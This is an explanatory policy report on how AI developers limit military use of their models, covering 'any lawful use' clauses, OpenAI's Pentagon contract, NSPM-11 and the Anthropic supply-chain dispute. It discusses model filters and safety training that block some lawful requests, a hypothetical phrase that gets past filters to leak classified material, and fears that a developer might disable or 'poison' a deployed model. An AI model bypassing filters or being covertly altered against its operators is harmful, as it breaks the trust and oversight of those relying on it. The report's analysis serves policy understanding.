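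The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation, reports that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine in late September 2022. Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones went dark, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said an attempt to encircle Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed because of the blackout. Ukraine later recaptured the town.

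The three people believed that Musk feared Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had earlier denied that he would do this. If the account is right, he was not enforcing any rule that Ukraine had broken. The power to cut off a customer for breaking the rules also lets a company cut off one that hasn't, for instance because its owner has changed his mind about the war.

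The Kherson episode is easy to confuse with a better-known story about Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage there to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his version was flawed.

SpaceX also tried to restrict what Ukraine did with working terminals. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the standard user agreement limited offensive use. According to SpaceNews, she accepted that soldiers used Starlink to communicate but objected to its use for controlling attack drones. She said SpaceX had taken technical steps to prevent this but would not describe them, and she admitted that she had not thought about the issue when the company sent the terminals. Her distinction is hard to apply because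 a commander can use a drone's video feed both to brief soldiers and to help them attack.

Russian troops were using smuggled Starlink terminals. SpaceX could have cut off every unverified terminal near the front, but Ukrainian forces had many more of these than the Russians did. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, warned in 2024 that such a cut-off would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations. The case for a cut-off grew stronger after Russia began fitting Starlink to large numbers of attack drones in late 2025, which let it hunt targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines.

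In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced two technical limits on Starlink terminals. Any terminal in Ukraine that travelled faster than 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes would restart, which made it nearly useless on a fast drone. SpaceX also began disabling terminals not on the Ukrainian government's list of approved users.

The speed limit immediately caused trouble for permitted users too. Ukrainians with terminals on ordinary vehicles received warnings about excessive speed, according to Militarnyi's *Defense Ministry Adviser*. The adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, called the limit a temporary emergency measure. Soldiers also complained of problems reconnecting terminals after registering them. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, reports Beskrestnov's view that the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious difficulties, but he was responsible for the issue at the defence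 ministry, so he had some reason to play down any difficulties.

The limits hurt Russia more, but they did not cripple its army. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, reports that Russians tried to recruit Ukrainians to register smuggled terminals and could also fall back on radio and fibre-optic cable. She expected slower communication and worse coordination, "but not the collapse of command systems".

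SpaceX had an advantage that AI developers usually lack, because the Ukrainian government wanted the restriction and could identify its own side's terminals. When a developer tries to restrict the government it is selling to, that government has the information needed to identify a breach but little reason to share it.

### Finding a breach on a classified network

On an ordinary commercial service, a developer can search all its customers' accounts for breaches of its use restrictions. Automated tools flag suspicious requests, and staff can then look at what else the same customer has done. On a classified network, the developer cannot see most of this evidence.

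Anthropic could not read even the risk scores for Claude Gov's prompts, so an employee who suspected a breach would have had nothing to check. Microsoft at least had records of its customer's storage use. A company that supplies a model to a classified network may not have even billing records, because another company may provide the servers.

News reports are also less likely when the use is classified. The Guardian found people willing to describe Unit 8200's use of Azure, and thousands of Google employees were free to discuss Maven with one another. In the United States, an analyst who tells a journalist about a classified programme risks prison. Few of the developer's employees have security clearances, so most can't learn enough to protest against a particular use.

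OpenAI's cleared engineers and monitoring software should detect more than Anthropic could. But a clearance doesn't give anyone access to everything on a secret network, and a cleared engineer who spots a possible breach may not be allowed to describe it to executives without the same access. The company would then have to decide whether to end a large contract based on reports from a few people who couldn't fully explain what they had seen.

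Even someone who can read every prompt may not recognise a breach. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone numbers and locations and asks which phones visited the same two addresses. This is ordinary intelligence work if the phones belong to foreign soldiers, but it may be domestic surveillance if they belong to Americans and the government bought the data from a broker. The prompt could be identical in both cases, so only someone who knows where the table came from can tell them apart.

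A restriction on a classified network therefore depends heavily on the customer's willingness to follow it. It can still prevent some uses, because military lawyers read contracts and an officer may decide against a use after a lawyer warns that the terms forbid it. In 2026 the Pentagon went to considerable trouble to remove limits that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It may have objected to them on principle, but it would also have had a practical reason to remove them if its own staff were obeying them.

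### The five kinds compared

The table's last column covers both weights that anyone can download and copies of closed models that the customer, or someone acting for it, runs on its own servers.

| Kind of restriction | Can the developer see a breach? | What can it enforce? | What remains after someone copies the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company principle | Usually, because the promise concerns its own work | Only its own conduct, and it can change the promise | The promise covers future work but has no effect on the copy |
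| Usage policy or contract term | Often on a service it runs; rarely on a classified network | Suspension on its own service; elsewhere, a claim for damages or a refusal to renew | The terms still bind whoever agreed to them |
| Licence on downloadable weights | Only if someone reports or publishes it | A lawsuit, if a court has power over the user | The licence still applies, but the user can ignore it |
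| Technical limit | It can see blocked requests on a service it runs, but may miss the ones that get through | It can block some forbidden uses automatically, along with some permitted ones | Safety training remains until someone removes it; filters and cloud-only hosting don't carry over |
| Withdrawal of service | It needs evidence from monitoring, journalists or other sources | It can end access to a service it runs, though the customer may go elsewhere | The copy keeps working; the developer can only withhold newer versions |

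## "Any lawful use" and what it permits

Most of the restrictions that developers place on military customers forbid things the law allows. A contract that permits "any lawful use" removes those restrictions and leaves only the legal limits that already bind the military.

The Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and the work they judge is often secret. A court will review their judgement only if someone who can show an injury sues. Some of the rules the lawyers apply are internal policies, which the Pentagon or the president can change without Congress.

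### From a memorandum to a contract term

In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered an under secretary to put standard "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that this second instruction covers technical restrictions as well as contractual ones. A developer that accepted the clause but kept a filter that blocked lawful requests would still not have done what Hegseth wanted.

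The Pentagon's earlier agreements had left open whether it could put the models to any lawful use. In February Under Secretary Emil Michael told investors that the department had signed with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI "without a lot of specificity". It now wanted to put their models on its own systems, and Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026) reports that he was negotiating to bring all four companies to the same terms. According to the commentator thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's contract had no clause permitting all lawful uses, and such explicit clauses are unusual in defence contracts. Most suppliers have never needed one, because they don't usually ask how the military will use their products.

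The Pentagon does not appear to have published its standard clause. A law firm's note on LexBlog said the language was not yet public, and no official text seems to have appeared since the July deadline. The best available substitute is the part of its contract that OpenAI released, which permits "all lawful purposes".

### Bought data about Americans

Many phone apps record their users' locations, and data brokers buy and resell these records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. That case was about records the government had forced a company to hand over. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a broker.

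The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant for such purchases. It said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the location data of phones in the United States. Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work, and the Pentagon's procedures under it restrict when intelligence staff may collect and keep information about Americans. But the procedures treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available, so staff can collect it more easily than private communications.

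Five searches in two and a half years is not mass surveillance, but the number may have been low partly because searching used to take a lot of work. Suppose a military command worried about threats to its bases buys a year of location data covering a million phones in a nearby city. A small team of analysts could follow a few dozen people, while a language model connected to ordinary database software could draft a profile for every phone, showing where its owner sleeps, works and worships. If the Pentagon's lawyers concluded that the purchase and the search were both lawful, a developer that had agreed to any lawful use would have no grounds to object to the profiles.

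OpenAI says that in their negotiations the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. The two sides could agree on that and still disagree about whether building a million profiles from purchased data counts as surveillance.

### A weapon that selects its own targets

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued as deputy secretary in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest published version dates from January 2023. The directive requires weapons that select and attack targets by themselves to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It does not require a person to approve each target.

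Suppose an officer sends a drone to search an area 20 kilometres across and attack any air-defence radar it finds in the next three hours. The officer has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. The directive can allow this. Senior officials would generally have to review the weapon before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The weapon would also need legal review and realistic testing. Under the laws of war, the officer would need good reason to believe that the drone could tell a military radar from a civilian one, such as an airport's weather radar.

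If the drone met all these conditions, using it would be lawful. Anthropic's terms would still have prohibited using Claude to choose the radar, but a developer that had agreed to "any lawful use" could not object.

Officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require. Hegseth's January memorandum added to the uncertainty. As Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observes, the memorandum requires only that uses of AI be lawful, but it does not withdraw the Pentagon's older preference for human control, so commanders may apply that preference differently.

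The directive may also have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. No update appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

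Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the January memorandum as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a June letter how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops by mistake. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the risks.

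Others want the update to deal with software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would keep the existing definitions but update them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system. This would matter to developers of language models because a model that ranks targets for an officer is not obviously a weapon under the present definition. The Pentagon may therefore be able to adopt one without the senior review that the radar-hunting drone would need.

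### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on 28 February 2026 and more wording on 2 March. It also announced three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract is narrower than these promises, and much of it repeats rules the Pentagon already had to follow.

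| What the clause provides | What it adds to existing rules |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Possibly a limit, but the published text does not name the protocols |
| The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | A contractual duty to follow those rules; no limit where they don't require human control |
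| It will not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval | The same |
| Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that use AI must undergo rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | Nothing new, unless the date fixes the version |
| Intelligence work involving private information will comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance laws, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives | Nothing new |
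| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Very little, because monitoring under any set of written rules is arguably constrained |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit | Nothing new; the Act already restricts the use of troops as police |
| **2 March:** the Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans | Probably a real limit |
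| **2 March:** this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal information | The clearest new limit, because it covers data the Pentagon may be able to buy lawfully |

Repeating an existing rule in a contract still has some value. If an officer ignores a Pentagon directive, that is normally an internal matter, and a supplier has no standing to complain. Once the contract requires compliance with the directive, the supplier can treat the violation as a breach and threaten to leave. The weakness is that the Pentagon can change the directive.

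The contract's clause on autonomous weapons is much narrower than the corresponding red line. OpenAI's announcement rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, but the contract prohibits it only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement. The Pentagon could say the officer exercised that judgement by choosing where and when to send the radar-hunting drone. On that reading, no rule requires human control over which radar the drone attacks, so the clause does not apply.

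OpenAI replies that it doesn't depend on the clause, because its cloud-only service, safety stack and cleared engineers also protect the red line. But if the Pentagon wanted to use the model in a data centre to pick targets, and the contract allowed it, OpenAI would have to use its technical controls to block something it had agreed to permit.

The surveillance terms improved considerably on 2 March. Under the February wording, the Pentagon could have argued that it was free to build profiles from a million phones as long as it followed its own procedures. The new wording prohibits deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, as that project would. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI describes that commitment but quotes no contract language for it.

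The new wording still has some loopholes. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could cite to argue that the clause bans only surveillance that is already illegal. The explicit reference to purchased data weakens that argument, since a ban on unlawful surveillance would hardly need to mention it. The clause covers "personal or identifiable information", so the Pentagon could also argue that it excludes location records without names, which brokers often describe as anonymous. But such records can usually identify someone, because few people share both a home and a workplace.

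### What "intentionally" does

The word "intentionally" protects the Pentagon from breaching the contract by accident. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a foreign spy's messages will sometimes find Americans in them, and counting every such case as a violation would be impractical.

But the word can also excuse much surveillance that officials expected, though they did not specifically seek it. Suppose an analyst hoping to find foreign agents asks which phones visited a foreign consulate in Chicago last year. The search returns 3,000 phones, nearly all belonging to Americans who needed visas. The analyst knew this would happen, but the Pentagon could say that it was looking for foreign agents and that collecting the Americans' data was incidental.

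American surveillance law has long made this distinction. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act forbids officials to target Americans intentionally, yet agencies have used it to collect large numbers of messages that Americans exchanged with targets abroad. If the Pentagon reads OpenAI's contract the same way, the clause would stop a project designed to profile Americans but might allow one that profiled them while looking for someone else.

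The word also makes a breach harder to prove. OpenAI's engineers might see the consulate search in their records, but they would have no access to the orders or conversations that showed the analyst's purpose. Lawfare argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the red lines are enforceable without knowing how the agreement is structured. OpenAI says it can verify compliance independently, but that is easier when a ban covers a type of request than when it depends on the user's intent.

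### Whether the date freezes the standard

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. If that is correct, weakening Directive 3000.09 would not change the contract's limits on autonomous weapons.

The published text only partly supports this. The contract gives the directive's date, and federal contracts commonly fix the version of a standard clause by printing its month and year, so a court could reasonably conclude that the parties meant the 2023 version. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, which most naturally means whatever policy is in force when the Pentagon uses the system.

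The surveillance clauses have the same problem. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. Citing the 1978 act would not be read as a commitment by the Pentagon to follow its original text. The contract also refers to "applicable" laws and directives, which usually means those in force at the time.

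The unpublished parts of the contract may include an express promise to keep today's standards, and OpenAI knows whether they do. But even if the contract froze Directive 3000.09 in its current form, the directive already allows autonomous weapons after senior review and lets the deputy secretary waive that review. The ban on deliberate tracking is better protected because the contract itself describes the forbidden conduct.

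### What the other companies accepted

Much less is public about the other agreements. On 12 January, three days after the date of his memorandum, Hegseth announced that Grok would be available on the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones. In May the Pentagon said it had agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their technology "for lawful operational use", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. That phrase probably means much the same as "any lawful use", but none of the contracts appears to be public in full.

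OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If Google and xAI accepted them, their contracts would also prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. If they signed only a general permission, OpenAI's contract would bar the Pentagon from using ChatGPT for that tracking, but the Pentagon could still use Gemini or Grok.

Live in the Future, a website that follows these agreements, reports that every company that signed accepted an "any lawful purpose" clause, and that one company besides OpenAI obtained a requirement for human oversight of missions involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. The site does not name the company, so the claim is hard to check. If it is right, the Pentagon was willing to negotiate some other terms as long as the company accepted the clause.

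### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

NSPM-11 applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. Trump used it to replace President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had listed AI uses that national security agencies were not to pursue. The permitted uses can therefore expand without a new law, and a company that has agreed to "any lawful use" also agrees to the additions.

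On surveillance, the new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and requires respect for civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls this lip service. The ban does not cover the difficult case, in which an agency buys data lawfully and has approval to search it.

The memorandum affects developers mainly through a passage about control. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary has the capability to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

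It isn't clear how much of this the final phrase qualifies. Read strictly, the phrase applies only to modification, so a company could never have the power to prevent use of a system, even with the government's approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports a looser reading, in which a company may not disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval. This reading is more practical, since a company sometimes has to take a system offline to repair it.

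Taken literally, the passage also covers many companies that don't develop models. Amazon can turn off a server, and Palantir can change which model Maven uses. To remove every such capability, the government would have to run all the equipment and software itself. The memorandum allows agencies to rely on contractual clauses, so when officials can't eliminate a capability, they will probably often accept a promise not to use it.

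The memorandum also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes contracts where the company is only a subcontractor, so a developer could lose work it does through Palantir or a cloud provider. The government can terminate for convenience, which usually means paying for work already done. It can also terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it liable for the extra cost of a replacement.

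The memorandum does not define a pattern or specify how many incidents make one. A single refusal to sign a clause seems unlikely to qualify, but refusing similar clauses from several agencies might, if officials treated a refusal to sell as conduct. The memorandum also does not provide a hearing for the company, though the company could still dispute a termination for default under ordinary contract law.

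Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing information about threats. They must report each waiver within 30 days to the president's assistants for science and technology and for national security. The Pentagon needed about six months to replace Claude on most classified work, so a one-year waiver could cover most of a similar transition, but it would be a poor basis for a long-term contract.

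The memorandum instructs officials and does not directly bind companies. A developer becomes subject to it when an agency puts the requirements into a contract or refuses to sign one without them.

### Whether a developer-run safety stack can comply

Three months before NSPM-11, OpenAI said it had full discretion over its safety stack and could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. The table shows how each reading of the memorandum would apply to such arrangements, assuming American forces depend on the system for their missions.

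| What the developer has or does | If approval matters only for modifications | If approval can excuse every kind of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training makes the model refuse some requests, and officials accepted the model after testing it | Probably complies, because the developer does nothing after delivery | Complies |
| Its filter blocks some lawful requests | Probably violates the rule, because the filter prevents some uses | Complies if officials approved the filter |
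| It makes a major update to the filter without asking | Violates the rule | Violates the rule |
| It can cut off the service after a breach | Violates the rule | Violates the rule unless officials have approved that power |

A developer can therefore run a safety stack under the looser reading, but without full discretion over it. OpenAI could comply by submitting each significant update for approval and agreeing to keep the service running during a dispute. The Pentagon might also decide that some uses, such as drafting emails, are not ones its forces "depend on for their missions", and leave the filters on those uses alone. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether they changed the agreement after June.

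Approval takes time, which could be a problem if the update fixes a security flaw. Suppose OpenAI discovers that a phrase gets past its filters and makes the model reveal classified material from another user's work. It would want to block the phrase at once, but unless officials had approved such emergency changes in advance, it might first have to find someone with the authority to approve the fix. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* describes a related conflict between NSPM-11, which pushes agencies to adopt AI faster, and an executive order Trump signed three days earlier on protecting the government from AI-related cyber risks.

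Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov fits the passage on control better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could not change the model or shut it down after delivery. By then, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic and was moving to a supplier that kept more technical control but whose contract permitted more uses. Under NSPM-11, the easiest limits to keep are those in the model's training and in the contract, but Hegseth's January memorandum discourages both.

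### The October rules

Two further sets of rules appeared in October 2026. One came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies and runs contracts that other agencies, including the Pentagon, can order from. In February it drafted a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA had removed that licence by June.

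The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials may also add it to existing contracts. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model or a product that includes one as an important feature. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. The company that signs the contract is responsible for following the clause and must pass most of its requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data for the AI system. A developer that sells only through a cloud company may therefore be bound as a subcontractor.

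*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides a company's terms of service where the two conflict. This could have seriously threatened use restrictions if the final clause had kept the licence for any lawful purpose. The final clause mostly concerns data protection and the reliability of the model's answers, so a developer's ban on designing weapons, for example, would not obviously conflict with it. The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use of the model at any time.

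Under GSA's terms, the contractor must tell the government within seven days about certain significant changes, including those that weaken the model's safeguards. Hegseth, in his memorandum, asks instead for models without safeguards that might block lawful military work. A company selling the same model to both would have good reason to maintain separate versions.

The clause does not apply automatically to contracts the Pentagon signs itself. Pentagon buyers will probably encounter it mainly when they order through GSA, whose standard multi-agency contracts were due to include it from 6 November.

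The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October in a memorandum from John Tenaglia, a senior procurement official, to acquisition leaders in the Army, Navy and Air Force, three military commands and the Pentagon's agencies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The memorandum carries out Trump's 2025 order against what he calls "woke AI", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Tenaglia supplied templates that officials can adapt, including contract wording and a list of documents to request from bidders.

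The officials who received the guidance must follow the White House's requirements, but they have some freedom over the wording. That wording binds companies only when they sign a contract containing it. Harper's account does not mention autonomous weapons, surveillance or the standard "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth had ordered nine months earlier.

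## The government's power to penalise a refusal

A developer that will not accept "any lawful use" can refuse to sign the contract. The government then has three possible responses. It can buy from another company, exclude the developer's product from its supply chain by forbidding contractors to use it on government work, or, if the law allows, compel the developer to supply it.

If the government hires someone else, the company loses one customer. It can lose many more if the government excludes it, because businesses that want army contracts may find it simpler to stop using its translators altogether. If the government compels the company, it loses its right to refuse. In early 2026 the Trump administration threatened to compel Anthropic and then excluded it under two different laws. A court in San Francisco has since struck down one exclusion, and a court in Washington has upheld the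 other.

### The legal tools

The Supreme Court recognised in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government has wide freedom not to buy. The main constitutional limit on that freedom is the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 1996 the Court held that this protection could extend to a Kansas rubbish haulier who said his county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. Officials may not drop a contractor to punish it for speaking on public matters, unless the government's interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's right to speak.

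Officials normally exclude a company from federal contracts through debarment, which is mainly for contractors that have committed fraud or performed badly. The company gets a chance to respond. Congress has created other procedures for technology that someone might tamper with.

Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Congress feared at the time that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its purchases. The defense secretary can use the section to keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces, but only if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion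 is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Congress must also receive an explanation.

Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the heads of other agencies can use it too. Judge Gregory Katsas described it in the Washington court's opinion, which is in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's file on the case. Under this section, the risk can come from "any person", and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it decides. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can act first and hear the supplier as soon as practicable afterwards.

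If a company sold the Army network routers with hidden code that copies messages to a foreign government, both laws would plainly apply. Now suppose the routers openly block a 501st user because the licence covers only 500. Hardly anyone would call that sabotage, but the company is controlling how its product works and denying the Army a function, which could be enough for Section 4713 to apply if it is read broadly.

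The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, and to fill them before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. In 2020 President Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators.

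An order for Claude on Anthropic's usual terms would fit the act fairly easily, but an order for Claude without use restrictions would be harder to defend. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are terms of sale and that a model retrained not to refuse requests is a different product. The government could reply that it wants the same product and that limits on military use aren't the kind of sales terms the rules protect.

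| Law | What officials must find | What it lets them do | Use against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A risk that an adversary will subvert a national security system, and no less intrusive remedy reasonably available | Keep the supplier out of those systems, including as a subcontractor | Hegseth invoked it on 3 March 2026; the San Francisco court ruled against him in August |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | A risk that any person will manipulate covered technology, and no less intrusive remedy reasonably available | Bar the agency's contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work | Hegseth invoked it on 3 March 2026; the Washington court upheld this in September |
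| Defense Production Act | An order is necessary or appropriate for national defence, and the company can fill it | Make the company accept the order and give it priority | Hegseth threatened to use it on 24 February 2026 but did not |

### From the first demand to the lawsuits

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every use restriction and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

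From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract wording. In January Hegseth issued his memorandum on "any lawful use", and Amodei published a long essay in which he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on how democracies use AI. Newspapers had reported both sides' positions by the time the two men met.

Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. By that account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense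 Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was too important to lose, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to stop, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

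A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media and declared that no business supplying the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from hosting Claude for anyone. It would also have stopped a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

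Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude the next day, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

Michael set out the reasons for the designation afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic told the Washington court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

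Anthropic had already sued by then. It filed two cases on 9 March because only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under Section 4713. The case in the federal district court in San Francisco challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued mainly that the military could not trust Anthropic. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, so a military that builds one into its operations has to rely on the developer's good faith. He thought Anthropic had forfeited that trust by insisting on terms stricter than the law and by taking private negotiations to the press, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting if the company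 thought the military had broken one of its restrictions.

He also said Anthropic had asked for an "approval role" in military operations. He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, the company's leaders said officials would have to call in real time to get an exception to either restriction. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, since it was offering to waive its own rule, but a commander would see the problem with having to call during an attack. If drones were approaching a ship and the software that assigns interceptors to them relied on Claude, an officer who thought this might count as autonomous warfare would have no time to call the company.

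Michael's other example was from an actual operation, during which an Anthropic executive talking to a military software supplier had questioned the use of Claude. He took this as a sign that Anthropic might try to interfere in future. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, it was objecting more to letting a supplier rule out those two uses than to losing them.

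Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but does not accept that it may supply a critical system and leave commanders unsure what the company will allow.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that its restrictions were open contract terms. Versions of them had been in force for about two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance and praised Claude's performance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale existing law was not written for. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the restrictions.

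Anthropic said it could not interfere with a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had it, and that a developer planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections beforehand. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for publicly criticising the administration.

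### The San Francisco rulings

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on 26 March. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. However, she ruled for some of the agencies that had taken no final action. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version.

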